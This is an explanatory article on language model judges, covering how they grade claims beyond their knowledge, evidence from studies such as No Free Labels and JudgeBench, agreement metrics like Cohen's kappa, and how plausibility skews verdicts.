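# How language model judges grade factual claims they cannot verify

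## How language models grade answers, and what lies beyond their knowledge

A language model acts as a judge when it grades an answer that another model wrote. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model". Models reply in free text, so a correct answer can take many forms. A script that looks for an exact match with a stored answer will reject "The composer came from Vienna" if the key says only "Vienna". Human graders have no trouble with this, but they are slow and expensive. A second model is faster and cheaper, so it now does much of the grading. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as MT-Bench and WildBench use judges to score and rank models. Developers also use judges in training. A model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and the model then learns from the better ones.

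A language model judge can return a verdict on any claim, even one it has no means of checking, and a verdict based on a guess looks the same as one based on knowledge.

### What a judge sees and what it returns

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), a study of language model judges in business and finance, distinguishes two basic set-ups. In single grading, the judge gets a question and one candidate answer, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it gets a question and two candidate answers, and picks the better one.

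Their prompts for single grading tell the judge to be impartial, look for mistakes, explain its reasoning and end with "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format that a script can read. The judge has only those two options, while the human experts who graded the same responses could also choose "Not Sure". In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked for a single word with no explanation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran automatic graders on more than 4 million responses and allowed four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct, and a label for responses that did not attempt an answer or that the grader could not assess.

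The pairwise prompts tell the judge to ignore the order, length and names of the two answers. Because a judge may still favour whichever answer comes first, Krumdick and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge chose a different answer the second time. Each of their pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer, but they point out that in practice both answers may be wrong and the judge will still pick one.

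The other contents of the prompt matter more than the format. In reference-free judging, the judge receives only the question and the candidate answer. In reference-guided judging, which MT-Bench already used for its mathematics questions, it also receives a reference answer, which is held to be correct. *No Free Labels* uses a prompt that includes the statement "the reference answer is always correct" and instructs the judge to begin by comparing the two answers. The judge then has to decide whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference, rather than whether it is true. A judge may also receive source material, such as documents or web search results, and then has to find the relevant passage before making a comparison.

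The difficulty of grading an answer depends on what the judge is given. Suppose a small town's library opened in 1911, but a candidate model confidently tells a user that it opened in 1907. The judge learned neither date in training. If it has a reference answer of 1911, grading is trivial because the years differ. If it has a page from the town archive, it needs to read the page carefully. If it has only the question and the answer, it can't tell whether 1907 is correct, but it is still instructed to give a verdict. Pairwise grading doesn't help much, because if a second candidate answers 1911, the judge has no basis for choosing between the two years.

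### Four ways for a claim to be out of reach

A claim lies beyond a judge's knowledge if the judge cannot establish whether it is true from reasoning and parametric knowledge (what a model can state from training, without documents or tools). One judge may be able to verify a claim that another cannot.

Often the judge never learned the fact, as with the library. How often this happens depends on the model and on how much people have written about the subject. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to that point and had it supply the missing piece. The smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, lacked 85% of the facts. The 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each lacked between 2 and 5%. These results are encouraging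 for judges built on large models, but they may not hold for facts outside Wikipedia, since developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they assemble training data and a small town's library may well have no article there.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, questioned models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. The models did well on share prices, which many web pages record, but there was no year for which they could reliably both produce and confirm the right lottery numbers.

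A judge may instead hold a false belief and be misled when it compares the candidate answer with that belief. If it had picked up 1907 from a careless web page, it would reject the correct answer, and could even give a reason. A judge can also hold two conflicting beliefs at once. Davidson and colleagues trained smaller open models on made-up facts, such as an invented cure for an invented disease, and later retrained them on a changed version. The models' own answers switched cleanly to the new version, but when asked to check the old answer, the models still accepted it alongside the new one. The new training text had not included a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news seldom includes one either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem. On questions about which song held a given place in the American charts in a given week, they were worse at rejecting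 a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

Some facts are newer than the judge's training, or were never public. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of the statement that Argentina's men are the football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final and out of date afterwards. A judge whose training ended before that final can therefore hold a belief that was once correct but is now false. Where there is no older fact to replace, as with the price in a private contract, the judge has no information about the answer. In both cases, more training on the text that existed when training ended would not have helped.

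The last case concerns reasoning. In one finance question from *No Free Labels*, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects the company's 2023 accounts. Accounting rules allow the company to spread the cost of cheap items like these evenly. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months that fall in 2023. The company has already paid $3,000, so it must record another $4,875 as owed. A judge could recall the rule correctly and still make a mistake in the calculation, and then it cannot verify a candidate's answer of $7,875.

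Davidson and colleagues note that for many problems, checking a solution takes less work than finding one, so a judge can sometimes verify a calculation that it could not have produced. It cannot check the library date this way, because the answer "1907" contains no reasoning steps.

### Testing what a judge knows

Researchers usually test whether a claim lies within a judge's knowledge by having the judge answer the question. Krumdick and colleagues used nearly all their models both to answer questions and to judge answers. Experts marked each model's own answers, and the researchers then sorted its verdicts by whether it had answered the question correctly. Judges without a reference answer agreed with the experts far more closely on questions they had answered correctly.

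But the test measures recall, while grading is closer to recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list at once. Language models show the same gap, and it can be large. For basketball games from around 2013, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time, but accepted the true score 80% of the time when shown it and rejected a false score 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about the score of such a game, and the model grades each person's answer separately. It will accept the true score and reject the false one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), and do the reverse in only 2.4%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither. The model is therefore quite a useful judge of these games, even though it would fail the usual test half the time.

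Their training experiments suggest why. Models from four open families could confirm a new fact before they could produce it, and they retained the ability to confirm it better when later trained on other material. Calderon and colleagues reach a similar view using a different method. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, yet they could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them across different wordings and directions of questioning. For example, a model may have stored the fact that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band first played there. In multiple-choice form, these reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones.

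Two further results also suggest that a model can hold knowledge it fails to express. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist subject, a model's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks held steady. The benchmarks test different facts, so this contrast is only suggestive. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that for 9% of questions, a scoring method that uses a model's internal workings ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A judge gives its verdict in words, so knowledge of this kind may not affect the verdict.

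So a judge that cannot answer a question may still be able to grade answers to it. Conversely, a model that has learned an updated fact will pass the test by giving the new answer, but may then accept the old answer from a candidate. A single correct reply can also be luck, so Calderon and colleagues sampled eight replies to each question and required a majority to be correct. Turning on reasoning in models built to reason at length before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. A test without reasoning will therefore underrate a judge that reasons before it grades.

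We can match the grading task more closely by showing the judge a true claim and a false one separately and checking whether it treats them differently. The result depends on which false claim we choose. As Davidson and colleagues remark, a model will reject "Banana" as the French capital far more readily than "London", and the false claims that matter in grading are the ones a model would actually write. The judge of the library date can still neither recall nor recognise the year, because the model holds no trace of it.

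### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 50 of which are correct. It accepts 45 of the correct answers and 35 of the incorrect ones. It correctly accepts 45 answers and correctly rejects 15, so its raw agreement with the truth is 60%.

That figure doesn't show how different the judge's two error rates are. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the judge marks correct, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it marks incorrect, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. As a result, the judge would put the candidate model's accuracy at 80%, when it is actually 50%.

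Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on correct answers (90%) and its accuracy on incorrect ones (30%), which gives 0.6. A judge that accepts every answer or decides by coin toss scores 0.5.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.6, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge's verdicts were independent of the true labels. The judge's verdict is "correct" 80% of the time and the true label is "correct" 50% of the time, so p_e = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

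Kappa also depends on the share of correct answers in the test set, even if the judge behaves the same way. The table keeps both error rates fixed and varies only that share.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 63 | 36% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 45 | 35 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.6 |
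| 90 | 81 | 7 | 84% | 0.18 | 0.6 |

Raw agreement varies from poor to respectable even though the judge doesn't change. Kappa varies less, but enough that values from a hard test set, where most answers are wrong, aren't directly comparable with values from an easy one. Balanced accuracy doesn't change, but on its own it can't show which of the two errors the judge tends to make.

Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with a related measure, Scott's pi. They object that kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's separate rate of marking answers correct, which partly removes a judge's tendency to grade generously from the score, even though researchers want to detect it. Scott's pi pools the two graders' verdicts first. In the example, the pooled share of "correct" is 65%, so chance agreement rises to 0.545 and the score falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. The choice of measure can considerably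 change how good a judge looks. One of their judges, Llama-3 8B, agreed with human graders on well over 80% of answers but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi.

All of these measures treat someone's label as the truth. This is fairly safe for trivia questions with short answers, where the human graders in *Judging the Judges* matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. Long answers in finance are harder to label. Krumdick and colleagues set aside 14% of their examples because the three annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they were unsure, so their figures cover only the clearer cases.

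## Whether a judge can grade a question it cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues conclude from their expert labels that a judge without a correct reference answer can be trusted only on questions it can answer itself. If they are right, more of such a judge's verdicts will be guesses on harder benchmarks.

### The argument from missing information

One argument for this conclusion needs no experiment. To separate correct answers from incorrect ones, a judge needs some information about the truth. In reference-free judging, that information must come from the judge itself. If the judge cannot answer the question, it lacks that information, so its verdict cannot be reliable.

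That a judge needs information is close to a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a judge has no information at all about whether the answers in front of it are true. It may be lenient or strict, but it will accept the same share of the correct answers as of the incorrect ones. Call that share a. The judge is right on a of the correct answers and on 1 − a of the incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy is

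(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 0.5

whatever the value of a, and its kappa is zero. Style complicates this a little. If correct answers happen to be better written, then good writing is itself weak evidence, and a judge can beat chance on a subject it knows nothing about.

A judge with no reference answer may still be able to check the working in the candidate answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) leave this out when they describe the judge's options in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. They say that such a judge has to rely on parametric knowledge or on tools, and that when it relies on knowledge alone it may lack the evidence for its verdict.

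The weakest part of the argument is the step from "cannot answer" to "has no information". GPT 5.4 could confirm many basketball scores that it could not supply, so a judge that cannot answer a question may still have a good deal of information about the answer. The argument does hold for the library date, because the judge has no information about it. For most other questions, researchers need to measure how much information a judge has when it cannot answer.

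### The experiment in *No Free Labels*

For their test, Krumdick and colleagues had nine analysts at a financial services company write 80 two-part conversations, making 160 questions, each with a worked reference answer. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had written the stored reference answers. They found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of those 40 references and corrected all 15 by hand. In one, GPT-4 had dropped a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) has an area of 0 instead of 3.

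Six models each answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three annotators marked each answer, under instructions to fail the whole answer if any part was wrong. After the researchers removed the ambiguous cases, 1,036 answers remained for single grading, and these formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the six models then acted as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the output format. The judges could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five runs.

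Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | Pairwise, no reference | Pairwise, self-written | Pairwise, human | Single, no reference | Single, self-written | Single, human |
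|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
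| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4o chose between two answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had answered incorrectly. When it used its own answer as a reference, the first figure rose to 0.86 and the second fell to 0.16. The drop makes sense because the reference was wrong on the questions GPT-4o had failed. With a human-written reference, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

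Phi-4's results fit the argument from missing information. On questions it failed, its agreement with the experts is indistinguishable from chance in both formats, whether or not it had its own answer to refer to. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 fit less well. Their pairwise kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 are low but well above zero, so these two judges still had some information about questions they had got wrong. The data therefore support the claim that a judge is bad at grading questions it cannot answer, but not the stronger claim they inspired, that it cannot grade them at all.

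The single-grading columns are hard to compare because kappa depends on the share of correct answers. That share is probably much lower on questions the judge got wrong, since other models will have got them wrong too. This may be why GPT-4o with a human reference seems to grade better on questions it got wrong (a kappa of 0.81) than on questions it got right (0.59). On F1, another accuracy measure the researchers report, the two figures are almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.86. The pairwise columns avoid the problem because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer.

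Krumdick and colleagues then asked whether a human reference helps because it contains the correct answer, because of its human style, or merely because it gives the judge a second text. They compared five conditions across all five judges, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. One condition used GPT-4o's own verified answers as references. Another used wrong references, which people made by changing the final answer in the human references while keeping the style. A third used random references taken from other questions.

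| Reference shown | All questions | Questions the judge answered | Questions the judge failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A verified answer from a model gives the judge most of the benefit of a human answer. A random reference does not help on the questions the judge failed, so the benefit comes from having the correct answer in the prompt.

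The wrong references lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22 on questions the judges could answer, mainly because judges now rejected correct answers. The judges had been told in the prompt that the reference was always correct, and they mostly followed it. A judge that always followed the reference would have rejected nearly everything and scored a kappa of about zero. When judges did accept an answer that contradicted the wrong reference, the usual reason was a reasoning error, such as claiming that two conflicting texts agreed. GPT-4o was the only judge seen to identify a reference as wrong and overrule it. In one case, the wrong reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct answer. On questions the judges had failed, a wrong reference made hardly any difference, presumably because agreement was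 already low.

A human reference can also make up for a judge's lack of ability. In single grading over all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o without one reached 0.47. On the pairs, every judge with a human reference also beat the alternatives the researchers tried. The best reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people will prefer) scored 0.44, and the best measure of word overlap with the human reference scored 0.28.

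### Are the failed questions simply harder?

Questions that a judge cannot answer are likely to be longer and more technical than those it can, and mistakes in the answers to them are likely to be easier to miss. Any grader might therefore do worse on them for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

The human-reference condition tests this well because it changes only the reference, not the questions or the candidate answers. If the answers were too long or too tangled for the judge to follow, a reference would not have helped so much. In pairwise grading, the gap between GPT-4o's two kappas shrinks from 0.48 without a reference to 0.09 with a human one. The gap also shrinks from 0.40 to 0.01 for Llama 3.3, from 0.75 to 0.16 for Phi-4 and from 0.44 to 0.15 for Qwen 2.5. Yi 1.5 is the exception. Its gap starts small (0.18) and stays about the same (0.21), although both kappas rise a lot.

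So difficulty is not the whole cause. But the recovery doesn't show what kind of help the judge needed, because the human references contain a full chain of reasoning as well as the final answer. A judge that didn't know an accounting rule would recover, and so would one that knew the rule but miscalculated. Finance questions often require both knowing the rule and doing the calculation.

The judge's agreement with the annotators may also overstate its accuracy. The annotators graded with the human reference in view, and they were instructed to treat it as correct even if they spotted an error in it. A judge given the same reference repeats the annotators' task, so some of its agreement with them may reflect the reference rather than the truth. Verified GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as the human references despite their different wording, which reduces this concern, but the same annotators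 had verified them.

Each judge also graded its own answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept their own mistakes more readily than other models'. A judge that favoured its own answers would look more competent on questions it had answered correctly than on those it had failed, even if it couldn't grade other models' answers at all. The kappas in the table appear to include these self-grades. At most one answer in six is the judge's own, so self-grading probably can't explain the whole gap, but kappas that excluded it would have been easier to interpret.

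The groups are also small, since GPT-4o failed 51 of the finance questions and 10 of the MT-Bench ones. On those 61 questions, its single-grading kappa is 0.16 ± 0.14 without a reference and 0.81 ± 0.13 with a human one. With a second, reworded prompt, the figures were 0.10 and 0.67 ± 0.21. Answers to the same question share whatever makes it hard, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. The difference between grading with and without a human reference is large enough to hold up despite these limits, but the difference between 0.16 without a reference and 0.13 with a self-written one is too small to do so.

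Four-fifths of the questions come from one field. All five judges date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers kept the same models when they revised the study in April 2026 because every new model needs another round of expert marking.

### When checking is easier than answering

A serious objection to the whole line of argument is that people can sometimes grade an answer with complete confidence even though they could not have found it themselves, at least not quickly. Someone asked for the two prime factors of 8,633 may take a while to find them, but once told that they are 89 and 97, the same person can confirm the product in under a minute.

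This works because the answer contains the evidence that it is correct. Anyone can check a completed sudoku against the rules, or check whether a step in a proof follows from the lines above it. For answers like these, the premise that the judge has only its own knowledge to draw on is false, because the judge gets its information about the truth from the page.

A bare date carries no such evidence, so the judge can confirm it only by recognising it. Davidson and colleagues make the same distinction between computational and factual checking. In their account, a model with too little text about a fact can neither produce nor confirm it. With more text it can confirm the fact, and with more still it can do both. A judge can therefore confirm some facts it cannot recall, but not those it has seen too little text about.

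Most answers that people want graded mix the two kinds of claim. In the telephone lease example, a judge can verify the arithmetic from the page, but it has to know already whether accounting rules allow the company to spread the cost evenly, because that is a bare fact.

Even a worked solution can be hard to check. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), researchers tampered with worked solutions and asked judges whether the answer followed. When the researchers deleted a required step, a judge with 26 billion parameters still passed 95.3% of the solutions, and the smallest judge, Gemma-4-E2B, passed 78.0%. Not all of these passes are errors, since passing a solution is defensible if a reader can infer the missing step from the rest. But noticing a gap requires reconstructing the derivation, which is much of the work of solving the problem. When the researchers inserted made-up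 supporting facts, the largest judge flagged 29.3% of the solutions, compared with 2.0% of the intact ones. Missing most of the made-up facts is what one would expect if a false fact is no easier to check inside a proof than on its own.

### Benchmarks that compare solving with judging

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the hunch that if a model answers a question correctly on only some attempts, it will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This is close to the claim of *No Free Labels*. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to hard questions with known solutions, and kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. Each of these yielded a pair of answers in the same style, one correct and one incorrect. Of the 350 pairs, 154 were on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and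 42 on programming.

A judge sees each pair twice, the second time in reverse order, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 50.9%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is true if the judge guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order is reversed. A judge that guessed separately each time would score only 25%.

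They then had four models try to solve the questions themselves. Each table cell gives the percentage of questions the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 / 51 | 53 / 54 | 59 / 75 | 74 / 60 | 55 / 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 / 62 | 62 / 66 | 61 / 66 | 88 / 64 | 65 / 64 |
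| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 / 56 | 68 / 54 | 63 / 70 | 67 / 50 | 58 / 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 / 49 | 43 / 43 | 38 / 64 | 64 / 26 | 40 / 47 |

Overall, the two figures are close for every model except Gemini, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is highly correlated with the ability to solve. However, this correlation is based on only four models. Tan and colleagues also prompted the judge to write its own answer first and then compare the candidates with it. This contributes to the correlation, because whether such a judge grades correctly will tend to depend on whether its own answer is correct.

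The results by category are more informative than the totals. In mathematics, all four models judged better than they solved, which fits the objection that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In coding, all four solved better than they judged, and Gemini's judging score of 26% is what it would have got by tossing a coin for each verdict. Code can be checked by running tests, but these judges could only read it. They had no practical way to use the evidence of correctness that a program contains, because working out what a program will do on every input by reading it can be harder than writing one that works.

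If the idea behind the benchmark is right, a model should do especially badly on pairs made from its own uncertain answers. Tan and colleagues tested this by building a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64.3% on the pairs made from GPT-4o's answers and 44.8% on those made from its own. The Claude pairs were somewhat harder in general, since GPT-4o's score also fell, from 56.6% to 53.9%, but that explains only a small part of Claude's drop.

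A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, from sudoku to graduate-level science. Models that were better at solving the questions tended to mark other models' solutions more accurately. They also measured how much a model's accuracy improves if it keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. In the long run, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct), so the gain is the precision minus the model's original accuracy. The judge in the earlier example accepted 80 answers, 45 of them correct, so its precision is 56%, and it would improve a model that is right half the time by only about six percentage points.

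Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, where answers can be checked. Gains were very small when a model graded its own work and larger when the judge came from a different model family. One reason may be that newer reasoning models already check their own work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, so another check by the same model had little left to catch. A model is also least able to see its own mistakes, because whatever led it to the wrong answer is still present when it grades.

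The most favourable evidence for judges comes from frontier mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three strong models write solutions to open-ended problems and then mark each step of their own work. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a judge can equal the solving rate without checking anything. If 60% of the steps are correct, a judge that approves every step will mark 60% of them correctly. To beat that rate, a judge only needs to make more justified rejections than unjustified ones. Doing so shows that the model can detect some of its own errors, but it is still far from reliable grading.

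*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) tested whether models could tell what follows from clinical statements. Checking was easier than answering for some kinds of question, but the same models were close to useless as judges for others. Judges were often right more than 70% of the time about solutions from models that were themselves right less than half the time. They were almost perfect on questions about what caused an outcome, but their accuracy was between 20% and 60% on questions that required combining several pieces of clinical information.

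### What stronger judges change

Most of the judges in these comparisons are now old, and newer ones are far better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench in March and April 2026, including two from *No Free Labels*.

| Judge | Released | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
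| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Over two years of progress in models, judges' kappa almost tripled on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, but barely rose on MT-Bench, where they record which answer people preferred. Knowing more helps a judge assess correctness much more than it helps it predict people's preferences, which fits the argument from missing information fairly well.

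Later models continue the trend, with exceptions. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two JudgeBench scores for each judge. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5 and 80.5, and a Qwen 3.6 model with only 27 billion parameters scored 90.9 and 87.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception, with scores of 71.4 and 66.9.

JudgeBench scores alone can't show whether the new judges have learned to grade questions they cannot answer or can now answer the questions. Tan and colleagues chose the questions because GPT-4o was unsure of them, and a 2026 model may know the answers. The questions and their solutions have also been public since 2024, so some may be in the training data. Norman and colleagues measured agreement, consistency and bias, but did not sort the verdicts by whether the judge could solve the question. Repeating the split from *No Free Labels* with current judges would show which explanation is right. The candidate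 answers and expert marks already exist, so experts would only need to mark each new judge's own 200 answers.

Indirect evidence suggests that the second explanation is the main one. On JudgeBench, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high lifted its score from 69% to 90% on reasoning puzzles and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. Extra reasoning helps a judge much more when it can work out the answer than when it has to know it. Davidson and colleagues found that for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how well GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models recalled or recognised the facts. Reasoning cannot retrieve a fact that a model never stored, though it did help the models that Calderon and colleagues tested to retrieve Wikipedia facts they had already stored.

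Many such facts remain. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four leading models about obscure subjects and had human annotators check the answers. Kimi-K3 recalled the complete answer 44% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37% and Claude Opus 4.8 35%. An incomplete answer may still contain much of the relevant knowledge, so the share of incomplete answers overstates how much the models would be unable to judge. Even so, these recall rates are far below the near-complete coverage that the largest models showed on Wikipedia facts.

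A judge's reliability therefore depends partly on the questions. A judge might be right 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 50% of the time on the rest. On a benchmark where it can answer nine questions in ten, it will be right about 90% of the time. On obscure material where it can answer only four in ten, it will be right 68% of the time. Anyone who validates the judge on the benchmark and then uses it on the obscure material will trust it far too much.

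## What a judge rewards when it cannot check a claim

Krumdick and colleagues found that when judges cannot answer a question themselves and have no reference answer, they agree only weakly with experts. A judge that cannot check an answer accepts false answers far more readily when they look right to it.

### What plausibility means

A claim's plausibility is how likely it seems to be true to a particular judge, given the judge's beliefs and how the claim is written. Researchers can measure it by asking a model whether an answer is correct and taking the probability the model assigns to "yes".

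Whether a claim is true depends only on the world, but its plausibility can change with the judge and the wording. Plausibility also differs from the probability of the claim given all the evidence. The town library opened in 1911, and a page in the town archive makes that date nearly certain, but a judge that has never seen the page may find 1907 just as plausible. Persuasiveness is how much a text changes its reader's confidence in a claim. A clever essay might be persuasive enough to raise a judge's confidence that the library opened in 1850 from 1% to 20%, yet the claim would still be implausible. "Paris is the capital of France" is highly plausible but not persuasive, because its readers already believe it.

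Plausibility has two parts, and the first is fit with what the judge has learned. For a judge that associates small-town libraries with the early twentieth century, 1907 and 1911 are both plausible dates for one, and 1650 is absurd. Lee and colleagues (2026) showed how strongly prior learning can affect scores by giving judges reference answers in which a wrong name replaced the right one. The judges only had to compare two texts, but their scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

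The other part is the manner of writing, meaning everything about an answer that can change while the claim stays the same, such as its confidence, citations, length, tone and layout. To isolate the effect of one of these cues, researchers have to keep the claim, and therefore the answer's correctness, fixed. If all the false answers in an experiment have citations and none of the true ones do, a wrong verdict may be due to the citations or to the judge's ignorance of the facts.

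### What an approval is worth

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are true, and a judge accepts 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 63 of the 70 true ones and 21 of the 30 false ones. Of the 84 answers it accepts, 63 are true, or 75%. The judge's approval therefore raises the chance that an answer is true by only five percentage points, from 70% to 75%.

In general, if a share p of the answers is true, and the judge accepts a share a of the true answers and a share b of the false ones, then

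P(true | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For a given p, the result depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a and b are equal, the result is p, so the judge's approval provides no information, however strict the judge is.

A real judge's approval can be weak evidence that a claim is correct. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well models check feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. If 70% of feedback were valid, approval by a judge with acceptance rates of 96% and 75% would raise the probability that a piece of feedback was valid only to 75%.

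Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the two rates on questions well beyond most judges' knowledge. Their 755 questions concern perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells, and ask for figures such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the true answers from 45,441 device records, so the results don't depend on a human marker's opinion. Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The table shows how three judges graded these answers when they were given only the question and the answer. The last column is calculated from the formula.

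| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy the judge reports | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 26% |

An approval from either small judge raises the chance that an answer is correct by about five points, while an approval from Claude triples it. But almost four in ten answers that Claude approves are still wrong.

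### Which way the errors run

Judges without a reference answer are more often too generous than too strict. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it would grade, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Across three languages, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Human annotators who marked a subset of the answers generally agreed with the changes.

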